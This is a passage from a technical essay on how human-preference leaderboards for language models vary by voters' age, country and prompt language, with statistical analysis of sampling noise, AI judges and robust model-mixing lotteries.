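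Petrova and colleagues measured how much groups disagree by averaging the absolute difference between each model's rank in a group and its overall rank. This difference averaged 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups.

Their main example is Magistral Medium:

| Voter's age | Magistral's rank in the US | Magistral's rank in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 1st | 2nd |
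| 55+ | 5th | 10th |

Magistral ranks from first among younger Americans to tenth among older Britons, but that range combines differences in age and country. From younger to older voters, it drops four places in the US and eight in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro does better with older voters and ranks first among them in both countries.

The pooled winner is not every group's favorite, since US voters aged 18 to 34 put Magistral ahead of it. But this is a mild disagreement about leading models, and even Magistral's tenth place is in the top half of the list. According to the launch post on Hugging Face, demographic differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

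Older voters also declare ties more often. The tie rate for the overall winner rises from 9.7% among voters aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those over 55. Each age group made at least 3,696 comparisons across the two countries, so this difference is almost four standard errors and unlikely to be chance. The tie rate for task performance rises from 32% to 39%, while the rate for communication style stays between 17% and 20% at every age. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell which model is more useful.

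Topic is another possible explanation for both the ties and the changes in rank. Participants choose what to talk about, and the formula has no term for topic. The most common topics were health (12.9%), sports (8.8%) and technology (8.1%). If the mix of topics differs by age, the rankings can differ too, even if everyone has the same tastes. Prolific used an AI model to label the conversations by topic, so a researcher with those labels could compare age groups within a single topic.

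### How much of a rank shift is bunching or noise?

As on Arena, a tiny change in preference can cause a large change in rank when scores are close. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that many of the lower-ranked models in their study are statistically indistinguishable.

These shifts in rank probably correspond to small changes in win rate. Model scores in the 2025 Arena votes had a standard deviation of about 66 points. If the 28 models in HUMAINE are spread about as widely, neighbours in the middle of the list are about 6 points apart. A shift of 2.8 places is then about 17 points, which changes a win rate by 2 to 3 percentage points. The shift of 1.3 places for ethnicity corresponds to about 1 percentage point.

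Sampling error also changes models' ranks. A standard error of 4 percentage points in a group's win rate is about 28 points on Arena's scale. If the group rankings came directly from each group's votes, chance alone would move models by two or three places on average, regardless of the trait used to define the groups. The shifts for ethnicity and politics are smaller than this, so the published rankings probably use the shrunken adjustments.

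This makes the result for age more convincing. The groups for all three traits are roughly the same size, and the votes determine how much the adjustments for each trait shrink. The adjustments for age could stay larger only if people of the same age agreed more consistently than people of the same ethnicity or party. But weaker shrinkage also leaves more noise in the adjustments, and Petrova and colleagues give no margin of error for the average shift, so we don't know how much of the 2.8 places is real.

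The difference between ethnicity and politics is too small to rely on. Ethnic groups disagreed more than political ones in the launch post on Hugging Face, but less in the final paper, which added one model and about 2,600 comparisons. Age groups disagreed most in both, and Prolific's *Product Updates* still listed age as the largest source of disagreement after Gemini 3 Pro had taken the lead. These results share many votes, so they are not independent confirmations.

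Magistral's drop probably overstates the typical effect, because Petrova and colleagues chose it from 28 models as an illustration. The best evidence that the drop is real is that it occurs in both countries, which have separate voters. Shuffling participants' ages within each country, as the test described earlier does with language labels, would show how often chance produces a drop this large and how much of the 2.8-place average is noise.

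### Combinations of traits

The formula adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it assumes that being over 55 changes a person's preferences by the same amount whether they support Labour or the Conservatives. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption on tie rates. For each pair of traits, they predicted the tie rate of every combination by adding the two effects, then measured how far the real rates differed from the predictions. These differences account for 7% of the variation between combinations for age and politics in the US, and for 50% for politics and ethnicity in the UK.

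Sampling error could produce departures of this size. In the US, the largest departure is 2 percentage points, and some combinations have only about 170 votes, so a tie rate near 10% has a standard error of 2.3 points. In the UK, the largest is 8.5 points, but Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, cast only 26 votes. A tie rate based on 26 votes has a standard error of about 6 points.

Tie rates also measure how often people decline to choose, not which model they choose. The test therefore can't show whether older Asian voters, for example, rank models differently than the formula predicts. If a model does badly only in a group defined by two traits, HUMAINE's published rankings might not show it.

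### What Prolific's 1% measures

By June 2026, HUMAINE had 50,769 votes with a clear winner, from 23,707 people. Prolific now plays down demographics. In the summary of its report, it says that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of how people judge, meaning what they weigh and how readily they pick a winner. Later in the report, it describes the 1% as the limit on predicting one person's vote from their age or country.

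The only 1% figure that Prolific ties to a measurement is the share of the variation in "engagement" that demographic group predicts, which is neither of the above. Prolific measures engagement by how much people write in their optional comments. People who write different amounts may still prefer the same model, so this figure isn't evidence about the ranking.

Two other results in the report are more relevant to the claim about how people judge. First, demographic groups hardly differ in how their ratings of task performance, style and so on relate to their choice of winner (Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is about 0.05). Second, a factor analysis, which looks for patterns in how ratings move together, gives nearly the same result in every group. Older and younger people therefore seem to use the rating form in the same way, though they could still choose different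 winners.

Prolific also tried to predict votes directly. Its best predictors used features of the conversation, such as length, structure and flattery, and were right about 66% of the time. Giving an AI judge a voter's past explanations changed its accuracy by only about one percentage point, and none of the voter profiles Prolific tried raised accuracy above 66%. This is better evidence that personal information does little to help predict a single vote.

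The same report nevertheless finds that model rankings differ between countries. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and the chat versions of GPT rank three to four places higher in the UK. Prolific describes the models favoured in the US as stronger on substance and those favoured in the UK as stronger on style.

A shift of three or four places among 51 models is small. If the models' scores are spread as widely as those in the 2025 Arena votes, adjacent models in the middle of the ranking are about 3 points apart, and the whole shift amounts to less than 2 percentage points in win rate. The average model has about 2,000 decisive votes. If half come from each country, the difference between its two win rates has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, which is larger than the estimated effect. Averaging several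 models from one family reduces the error, but the difference between countries still needs to be confirmed on new votes.

### How 1% of the variance can change the winner

Prolific explains the apparent contradiction by saying that demographics are weak for predicting individuals but real in the aggregate. The arithmetic supports this. For a pair of models, the share of the variance in votes that group membership explains is:

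share explained = Σ w_g (p_g − p)² / (p(1 − p))

Here w_g is a group's share of the votes, p_g is the first model's win rate in that group, and p is its win rate overall. The expression equals H, the quantity proposed earlier for testing language differences, divided by the number of votes.

Two groups can prefer different models even when group membership explains only 1% of the variance in votes. Suppose two groups of equal size vote on models A and B, and A wins 55% of votes in one group and 45% in the other. A's overall win rate is 50%, and each group's rate differs from it by 0.05, so the variance between groups is 0.05², or 0.0025. A single vote has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Group membership therefore explains 0.0025 / 0.25, or 1%, of the variance.

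| A's win rate in each group | Sizes of the groups | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | Equal | 0.04% |
| 55% and 45% | Equal | 1% |
| 60% and 40% | Equal | 4% |
| 75% and 25% | Equal | 25% |
| 55% and 35% | 93% and 7% of votes | 1% |

The percentage is small because individual votes are hard to predict. In the second row, knowing a voter's group raises the chance of guessing their vote correctly only from 50% to 55%. But with 1,000 votes from each group, the 10-point gap would be more than four standard errors, so it would be easy to detect.

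Even a good predictor explains little of the variance in votes. One that is right 66% of the time, and equally confident about every vote, explains only about 10%. If demographics explained 1% of the variance, they would therefore explain about a tenth as much as everything Prolific could measure about the conversations.

The last row matters most for worst-group performance. Model A wins 53.6% of all votes but loses nearly two-thirds of those from the smaller group. Group membership still explains only about 1% of the variance because the formula, like a pooled win rate, weights each group by its size. A leading model can therefore serve a small group badly even when group membership explains little of the variance.

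This calculation doesn't show that HUMAINE contains any gap that large. If a typical age group's win rate differs from the overall rate by 2 to 3 points, as the estimate from rank shifts suggests, age explains only about 0.25% of the variance in votes. Differences of that size can reverse the order of two closely matched models, but a model that wins 60% of its comparisons overall would still win well over half in every age group.

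Researchers could use the released votes to directly calculate the figure that Prolific seems to promise in its summary. For each pair of models with enough votes, they could compute the share of variance that age or country explains, subtract the amount expected by chance, and average over the pairs. They should also report each group's win rates, since the share of variance alone doesn't show which group loses.

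### Judgement styles

If demographics don't explain much, Prolific argues, differences in how people make up their minds might. Its analysts took 48,864 decisive votes and compared the four detailed ratings in each with the overall winner. They sorted the votes into three families:

| Family | Share of votes | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | About 42% | The detailed ratings all favour the overall winner, with at most one tie |
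| Focus | About 41% | Some ratings favour the winner and the rest are ties |
| Flip | About 17% | At least one rating favours the loser |

A finer division gives 15 patterns. In the most frequently compared pairs of models, a model's win share differs by 25 to 40 percentage points between patterns, far more than between demographic groups.

That comparison is partly circular, because the ratings that define the pattern are closely related to the vote that the pattern is supposed to explain. Suppose everyone judges answers the same way. In half of all comparisons, the two answers are equally accurate and people choose the better-written one, which is A's 65% of the time. In the other half, the answers are equally well written and people choose the more accurate one, which is B's 65% of the time. Sorting the votes afterwards would show A winning 65% of the "style" votes and 35% of the "accuracy"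 votes. That 30-point gap would come entirely from differences between the answers, not between the voters.

Prolific acknowledges that these patterns describe judgements after the fact and can't predict them. They also can't replace demographic groups in a worst-group analysis, because nobody knows which pattern a vote belongs to until it is cast.

Some evidence suggests that the patterns reflect stable habits. Among the 9,681 people who voted at least twice, voters were on average 2.7 times as likely to repeat a pattern as expected by chance, even with different models and topics. A voter's past behaviour also helps predict whether they will call a tie. But some of this consistency may come from how people fill in forms. Someone who hurriedly clicks the same side for all five ratings will produce a sweep every time, whatever they think of the answers.

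A fairer test would assign each person a style based on their early votes and then compare win rates in their later votes. The difference would probably be much smaller than 25 to 40 points, because the later votes couldn't influence the assignment. HUMAINE has 2,386 people with five or more votes, so researchers could use this test to look for broad differences, but they would have few votes for any one pair of models.

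Prolific plans to ask participants about their psychology, their attitudes to AI and how they make decisions, then test whether the answers predict how they judge. Its modest target is to beat the association of about 0.1 that demographics achieve. A correlation of 0.1 explains 1% of the variance. By the arithmetic above, a trait that only just beat this target could still strongly affect which model wins in a group, but the study focuses on how people decide rather than which model they prefer.

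### Prolific's commercial interest

Prolific sells access to the kind of participants that HUMAINE uses. On its home page, it offers "human feedback from representative populations" for training and testing AI. The original paper argues that open arenas with self-selected voters hide differences between groups, which is a reason to pay for a balanced sample. The 2026 report argues that demographics are not enough and that researchers should measure the person in more depth. That also suits Prolific, which advertises evaluators it has profiled by behaviour and expertise as well as demographics.

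The interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and outsiders can check some of them. Petrova and colleagues released the ratings along with voters' demographic traits, and Khalaf and colleagues have used them to test mixtures of models on groups defined by ethnicity and politics. But Prolific withholds the conversations to keep developers from training models on them. Outsiders can test whether older voters prefer different models, but they can't read the answers to find out why.

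## Separating the language of the prompt from the person who votes

A model that loses on Polish prompts may write poor Polish. But Polish speakers may also ask for different things or prefer different answers, or the site may have collected their votes under different conditions. A ranking by prompt language doesn't separate these explanations, which call for different remedies. More Polish training text would help a model that writes poor Polish, but not one that writes Polish well and gives answers Polish speakers dislike.

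People in different countries prefer different answers, even when they judge the same text. Nobody has yet shown that this explains why Arena's rankings differ by language. An experiment with bilingual voters could show whether it does, and would be fairly cheap.

### Four explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: the model writes or reasons worse in the language | The gap appears whoever votes, and shrinks if a translator supplies the model's English answers instead | Have the same people judge answers in both languages |
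| Tasks: people use the language for different requests | The gap shrinks within a single kind of task | Use the same prompts in both languages |
| Taste: speakers of the language like different answers | The gap follows the voters, even when they write in English | Have different groups judge identical answers |
| Sampling: the site collected the votes differently, or there are too few | The gap shrinks among votes from the same weeks and pairs of models, or disappears in new votes | Collect new votes under equal conditions |

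Sampling noise should be considered first, because it can explain most of the reversals in the 2025 Arena votes. The other explanations matter for gaps too large to be noise, such as the one between Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B in Japanese.

### How much the task can explain

A different mix of tasks can reverse the order of two models even if ability and taste are the same everywhere. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons about code and 45% of all others, in both Polish and English. If code makes up 40% of Polish prompts and 20% of English ones, A wins 51% of the Polish votes and 48% of the English votes. With two kinds of task, the gap is a simple product:

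gap = (difference in the task's share) × (difference in win rate between tasks)

If a task is 20 percentage points more common in one language, and a model's win rate on it is 15 points lower than on other tasks, the model's win rate in that language falls by 0.20 × 15, or 3 points. Both differences have to be large to produce a large gap. On Japanese prompts, Llama's win rate against Haiku is at least 13 points below its overall rate. For a task that is 30 percentage points more common in Japanese to explain that gap, Llama would have to do about 43 points worse on it than on other tasks.

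To find out how much rankings depend on the task, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, analysed ten models from the 2025 Arena release. They let a model's strength depend on which of the release's ten task labels, or tags, a prompt has:

θ_i(x) = β_0i + Σ x_k β_ik

Here β_0i is model i's strength on a prompt with no tags, x_k is 1 if the prompt has tag k and 0 otherwise, and β_ik is how much tag k raises or lowers that strength. The difference between two models' θ values then determines the win probability, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

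They then work out which places each model could hold. For each model, they calculate intervals for its lead over the other nine, wide enough to cover all nine leads at once. If three models are reliably ahead of it, its best possible place is fourth. If two are reliably behind, its worst is eighth. These are some of the results for prompts with a single tag, with the range of possible places in brackets:

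| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2nd (1–4) | 3rd (2–7) | 3rd (2–9) | 3rd (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1st (1–4) | 4th (2–9) | 10th (6–10) | 1st (1–7) |
| Grok 4 | 5th (3–8) | 1st (1–2) | 1st (1) | 2nd (1–7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4th (1–8) | 7th (2–9) | 5th (2–9) | 4th (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10th (9–10) | 10th (10) | 8th (2–10) | 9th (7–10) |

The range covers almost seven of the ten places on average across all ten models and ten tags. Most of the apparent differences between tasks are therefore too uncertain to act on, as Avelar Menendez and colleagues conclude. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, could hold the same place in all four columns.

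Qwen-Max and Grok 4 are exceptions. Qwen-Max ranks between first and fourth on code but no higher than sixth on prompts tagged for specificity. The contrast is sharper for combinations of tags. Grok 4 ranks last on prompts with six tags typical of difficult coding and first on creative prompts, and its range of ranks is a single place in both cases. If speakers of a language used Arena mainly for code, Grok 4 would drop in that language's ranking even if they liked everything else about it.

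These ranges are probably somewhat too narrow, because the analysis treats votes on successive turns of one conversation as independent. The single-tag rankings may also describe prompts that people seldom write, since real prompts often have several tags. But the method would suit the language question well, because adding the prompt's language to x would show how much of a language gap remains when the tasks are the same.

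Search Arena, a tab on Arena's website for comparing models that search the web, provides a second check on the mix of tasks. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) released 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from March to May 2025 in *Search Arena*. English accounts for 58.3% of the data, Russian for 11.8% and Chinese for 7.0%. An AI model sorted the prompts into nine categories of intent and classified only 19.3% as requests for a fact.

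Voters generally preferred longer answers, but less than half as strongly when they were looking up a fact. When two models are otherwise equal, an answer that is longer by one standardised unit wins about 58% of votes overall and 54% on factual questions. Concise models would therefore do slightly better in a language whose speakers look up more facts. The release has about 2,800 Russian conversations, enough to measure the share of factual questions to within about 1.5 percentage points, so researchers can check whether that share differs from the share in other languages.

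### People from many countries, all writing in English

To separate voters' tastes from models' ability in a language, a study can fix the language and vary the people. The best-known example is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them all talk in English to a selection of 21 models. Participants opened each conversation with their own prompt and rated up to four models' answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models were instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer, which limited the effect of length on the ratings.

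Some models' ranks changed a lot when Kirk and colleagues used only one region's ratings. Compared with the overall ranking, a small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four in the US. The models' ability in other languages can't explain these changes, because everyone wrote in English.

Chance could explain these changes in rank, though. About 600 participants belonged to the US and UK samples, which leaves about 900 for the rest of the world. If a region had 150 people, each model would have about 150 opening answers there, and its win rate would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the models were spread as widely as in the 2025 Arena votes, one standard error would equal nearly three places in the ranking. The largest move among 21 models would be about six places by chance,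 or about four in the sample of 300 Americans. The moves that Kirk and colleagues highlight are hardly larger than this. They also found that rankings from random samples of 100 people were very noisy.

Topics also differed between regions. For instance, Americans asked about abortion more often than people from anywhere else. Across all topics, 11% of the links between personal traits and choice of topic were statistically significant at a level where chance would produce 1%. So although PRISM removes language ability as an explanation, it doesn't separate the effect of people's tasks from the effect of their tastes.

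Individual tastes do differ. Kirk and colleagues found that people who had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still rated the answers differently. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among four.

The choice of voters can also affect which groups are badly served. Kirk and colleagues used the US data to simulate 100 people choosing one model for everyone. Compared with a model chosen by a representative 100, a model chosen by 100 white people tended to satisfy the whole population slightly more but non-white people less. PRISM's models are now long out of date, and later work has mostly used the data for other purposes. *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, uses the participants' profiles to adapt models to individual users.

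### The same answers in five countries

The strongest evidence that taste varies between countries comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta. They surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60, such as asking for productivity hacks or help talking to one's mother, and chose the best of four short answers for each.

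One of the four answers was Llama 3.3 70B's default. The same model wrote the other three under instructions to express different values, such as more traditional or more secular ones. Professional translators then put the prompts and answers into the local language. Apart from a few prompts that didn't suit every country, participants in every country judged the same answers to the same requests, so neither the mix of tasks nor the model's ability in Portuguese or Hindi could affect the result.

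The default answer's popularity still varied widely:

| Country | Chose the default answer | Implied win rate against an average alternative |
|---|---|---|
| US | 61% | 82% |
| Italy | 53% | 77% |
| France | 51% | 76% |
| Brazil | 45% | 71% |
| India | 35% | 62% |

The last column assumes that the Bradley-Terry model, which describes choices between two answers, extends to choices among four. In the US, for example, the other three answers shared 39%, or 13% each on average, which gives 61 / (61 + 13), or 82%.

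With about 60,000 choices per country, sampling error can't explain a 26-point difference between the US and India. Careless answers can't explain much of it either. They would pull the Indian figure towards 25%, but to produce the whole gap, about 72% of Indian participants would have had to choose at random, even if no American did. Clumsy translation may explain part of the gap, although it would have affected all four answers.

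The difference between countries is far larger than HUMAINE's estimated differences between the US and the UK. But even in India, people chose the default more often than the average alternative, so the preference did not reverse. The survey compares different answers from one model, so it can't show which company's model people in each country would rank first.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise how similar the countries are. They scored each person's choices on two scales from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and one from security to self-expression. Scores varied greatly within each country, but the scales didn't explain differences between countries. However, the main version of this analysis leaves out choices of the default answer, which differ most between countries.

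About half of the Indian participants chose to take the survey in English and half in Hindi. Comparing the two halves would hold the country fixed and vary the language. It wouldn't isolate the effect of language, because people who prefer to read English probably differ in education and region from those who prefer Hindi.

The survey also suggests that arenas may understate differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues drew four ordinary answers from each of 21 models, and on average only 15% of these sets included an answer with traditional values. A voter who wants such an answer usually can't vote for it, because neither model has written one. Their vote is then between two answers that they may like equally little.

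To provide more varied choices, they also released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. For the opening prompts, the annotators chose among three deliberately varied answers and a default answer from Llama, so the dataset, like the survey, is better for studying people's preferences than for ranking rival models.

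### When the language changes the answer

In an arena, unlike in this survey, each model writes its own answer in the language of the prompt, and the content can change with the language. When Zhang and colleagues asked a small Llama model to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, its English answer stressed civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi answer stressed free access, neutrality and saving time. Across the 21 models, English answers almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, but some models' Hindi answers moved towards tradition and security.

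*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) finds similar effects in personal advice. It compares answers to matched prompts in 12 languages and reports that giving a model a persona doesn't produce the same style of advice as prompting it in the language itself. In a check on 100 prompts and three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, two automatic judges agreed on 13 of 15 differences in style. No bilingual readers voted on the answers, so the result doesn't show which version people would prefer.

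The term "ability" therefore doesn't cover everything a model contributes to a language gap. A model could write flawless Hindi and still lose votes on Hindi prompts because its Hindi answers take a different approach from its English ones.

### Automatic judges in place of voters

Arenas collect too few votes in small languages to separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the voter. An AI judge could supply thousands of comparisons overnight, but its reliability outside English depends on what researchers ask it to do.

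*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on choosing between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions in 15 languages. All seven were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some scored close to chance. The gap between English and other languages was wider in subjects such as psychology and economics than in maths and engineering.

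*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) reports much more stable results in 23 languages. Its judges often picked the better of two answers more than 90% of the time. But when they marked each answer separately, identical content received about half a point more out of five in some languages than in others. Hindi and Hebrew were among the most generously marked.

The two results are compatible. The 23 languages don't include Swahili or Yoruba, and an exam question requires the judge to know the subject as well as the language. The stable pairwise results are the relevant ones for an arena, because raising both answers' marks by the same amount doesn't change which one wins.

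Both studies, however, use pairs with a known better answer, translated from English. A judge's score of 95% in Hindi therefore measures agreement with the labels from the English originals, and neither study recorded which answers Hindi speakers would have chosen.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, did compare a judge with native speakers, though only one each for English, Korean and Chinese. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

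κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which the two agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.66 for English, 0.63 for Korean and 0.65 for Chinese. When neither the judge nor the person called a tie, they chose the same answer 88% to 93% of the time.

This is encouraging, but with about 100 items per language, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly ±0.13, so the judge could be noticeably worse in Korean than in English without the test detecting it. One annotator also can't represent a whole country's preferences. And the prompts were translations of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so some pairs compared a refusal with a useful answer, which is an easy choice in any language.

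Arena votes are harder to predict. When three experts reviewed 100 Search Arena votes, they agreed with the original voter only 68% of the time, excluding ties. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it, so an outside judge, human or automatic, has to guess.

A judge can get every clear-cut pair right and still rank the wrong model first for a group of voters. Suppose one answer is plainly better in half of all comparisons, and models A and B supply it equally often. The other half depend on taste. Local voters choose A in 60% of these, while the judge, trained mostly on English preferences, chooses A in 40%. A then wins 55% of the voters' comparisons but only 45% of the judge's. The judge could agree with the voters on as many as 90% of comparisons and still reverse the ranking, because its mistakes would all favour B.

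More automatic votes wouldn't fix this, since they would repeat the same mistake with a smaller margin of error. A safer approach is to have the judge vote on everything, ask people to vote on a random subset, and use the difference between the two to correct the judge's result:

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all pairs + (people's − judge's win rate on the shared pairs)

If the judge agrees with voters 90% of the time, this method needs about 40% as many human votes for the same precision, so distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even split would take about 150 votes instead of 384. At 68% agreement, the correction is noisier than counting the human votes alone, so using the judge saves no votes. The method therefore helps most where voters' preferences are easy to predict, and small languages would still need some voters of their own.

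### The missing experiment

To separate ability from taste, researchers need people who can judge both languages. For Polish and English, an experiment could work as follows:

1. Bilingual participants write a prompt about something they actually want to know, then write it again in the other language.
2. The same two models answer both versions.
3. The participants vote on both pairs of answers, in random order and a few days apart so that they don't simply repeat their first vote.
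4. People who speak only Polish, and people who speak only English, vote on the answers in their own language.

The tasks and models are the same throughout. If the bilingual participants prefer A in English and B in Polish, the answers most likely differ in quality or content between the two languages. If they prefer the same model in both languages but the other two groups disagree with each other, taste is the better explanation. A further test would be to have a translator put A's English answers into good Polish. If those translations beat B's answers, A's problem is its Polish or the content of its Polish answers, rather than a general dislike of its approach.

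Having each participant vote in both languages reduces the number of votes needed. If participants choose the same model in both languages 70% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between the languages would require about 235 prompts, or 470 votes. At HUMAINE's rates of 15 minutes per comparison and £9 an hour, participants' pay would be about £1,060 for one pair of models. Detecting a 5-point gap would take four times as many votes and cost about £4,200. Detecting a gap as large as the one between Llama and Haiku in Japanese would take only about 140 prompts.

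The fourth step is the weakest, because those voters would be judging answers to someone else's question. It is still necessary because bilingual people may be closer in taste to English speakers than their neighbours are, so relying on their votes alone could understate a difference in taste.

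## Choosing models for the worst-off group with robust lotteries

A service that answers prompts in several languages has to choose its models before anyone knows why win rates differ between languages. Khalaf and colleagues propose splitting requests among several models so that the lowest win rate in any group is as high as possible. They call the resulting mixture a robust lottery.

On the 2025 Arena votes, the method replaces Gemini 2.5 Pro with a mix of four models, and the win rate in the worst-off language rises from 29% to 44%. But the method chose the mix using those same votes, so noise could account for much of the rise. A service can also see which language a prompt is in, so with enough votes it would do better to choose models separately for each language.

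### Choosing a model as a game

The method treats choosing a model as a zero-sum game between two players. Each secretly picks a model. If the first player picks model i and the second picks model j, the first scores M_ij, the margin of i over j, and the second loses the same amount. These margins form a matrix with a row and a column for every model.

If one model beats all the others, picking it is always safe. Otherwise the game is like rock-paper-scissors, where every fixed choice loses to something and the safest strategy is to choose at random. A maximal lottery is the set of probabilities, p, that does best against its worst opponent:

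maximise over p: min over j of Σ_i p_i M_ij

The rules are the same for both players, so the best margin either can guarantee is zero, which is a 50% win rate. For a service, p_i is the share of requests it sends to model i.

Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, they don't assume that each model has a single strength, so they still work when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If one model beats every other, they always choose it, while a Bradley-Terry ranking can fail to put it first.

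### How a small shift in votes can change the lottery

Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two languages. Within each language, the preferred model in every pair wins 80% of comparisons, a margin of 0.6. English-language voters prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish-language voters agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, so their preferences form a cycle.

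In the pooled votes, model 1 always beats model 2, and model 2 always beats model 3. Only the result between models 1 and 3 depends on the English share of the votes, α:

M_13 = 0.6α − 0.6(1 − α) = 0.6(2α − 1)

If more than half the votes are in English, model 1 beats both others and gets every request. If less than half are, the pooled votes form a cycle too. In a cycle of three, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives these lotteries:

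| English share of votes | Model 1's win rate against model 3 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.6% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 49% | 49.4% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 25% | 35% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 0% | 20% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

When the English share falls from 51% to 49%, model 1's win rate against model 3 falls by about one percentage point, but model 1 loses half its requests. Arena's language mix can easily shift that much, as Russian's share of the votes has.

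Both lotteries also leave one language with a low win rate. Model 1 alone wins 20% of Spanish comparisons with model 3. An even mix of models 1 and 3 wins 35% of Spanish comparisons with model 3 and 35% of English comparisons with model 1.

### The robust lottery

A robust lottery drops the assumption that the language mix is known. It starts from the observed shares of the votes, w⁰, and allows any other set of shares, w, that moves at most a fraction ρ of the total weight from some groups to others:

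½ Σ_k |w_k − w⁰_k| ≤ ρ

The radius ρ runs from 0 to 1. The lottery then maximises the margin against the worst opponent under the worst allowed shares:

maximise over p: min over w, min over j of Σ_k w_k Σ_i p_i M_ij^(k)

Here M^(k) is the margin matrix for group k. At ρ = 0 the group shares are fixed, so the result is the ordinary maximal lottery. At ρ = 1 all the weight can move to a single group, so the lottery maximises the worst-group win rate.

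In the three-model example, the robust lottery at ρ = 1 sends two-thirds of requests to model 1, one-third to model 2 and none to model 3. To see why, let x be model 1's share and give the rest to model 2. Two results limit the guarantee:

win rate against model 1 in English = 50x + 20(1 − x) = 20 + 30x

win rate against model 3 in Spanish = 20x + 80(1 − x) = 80 − 60x

The first rises with x and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at x = 2/3. Both are then 40%:

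| Opponent | Model 1 alone, English | Robust lottery, English | Model 1 alone, Spanish | Robust lottery, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Model 3 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 40% |

The guarantee doubles from 20% to 40%, but performance against models 1 and 2 drops by 10 points in both languages. No single model can guarantee more than 20%, so the improvement requires mixing models.

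But the mix sends a third of the requests to model 2, even though voters in both languages prefer model 1 to it four times out of five. The mix includes model 2 only because it beats model 3, the one model that Spanish-language voters prefer to model 1. Khalaf and colleagues prove that a robust lottery never includes a model that does worse than some other model against every opponent in every group, but the rule doesn't exclude model 2 because of its result against model 3. Most people whose requests went to model 2 would have preferred model 1's answer, which is a reason to doubt that performance against the strongest possible opponent is the right standard for how well a service treats its users.

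A smaller radius gives a milder mix. Suppose 60% of votes are in English:

| ρ | Lowest English share allowed | Model 1 | Model 2 | Guaranteed win rate | Guarantee of model 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 91% | 9% | 47% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 83% | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 77% | 23% | 43% | 32% |
| 0.6 or more | 0% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 20% |

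Here the guarantee is the lowest pooled win rate against any opponent at any allowed English share. The robust lottery changes gradually with ρ, but the maximal lottery jumps once the English share falls below half.

### Why this is a linear program

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Standard software solves such problems quickly even with thousands of unknowns. At ρ = 1, the robust lottery takes this form:

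maximise t

subject to Σ_i p_i M_ij^(k) ≥ t for every opponent j and group k, with Σ_i p_i = 1 and every p_i ≥ 0

The margins are known, so each constraint is a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities. With 23 models and four languages, there are 92 constraints, one for each opponent in each language.

Smaller values of ρ add a search for the worst shares within the main search. If ρ is no larger than the smallest group's share, the worst shift takes weight ρ from the group where the mix does best against an opponent and gives it to the group where it does worst. The constraint for that opponent becomes:

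average margin − ρ × (highest group margin − lowest group margin) ≥ t

In the example with ρ = 0.3, the mix has a margin against model 3 of 0.6 in English and −0.4 in Spanish, or 0.2 on average. Subtracting 0.3 × 1.0 leaves −0.1, which corresponds to the 45% win rate in the table. For larger ρ, a standard technique called duality replaces the inner search with more linear constraints. The number of constraints added is proportional to the number of models times the number of groups.

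A buyer can add further linear constraints, such as a limit on average cost or a minimum score on another test.

### The four-model mix on Arena

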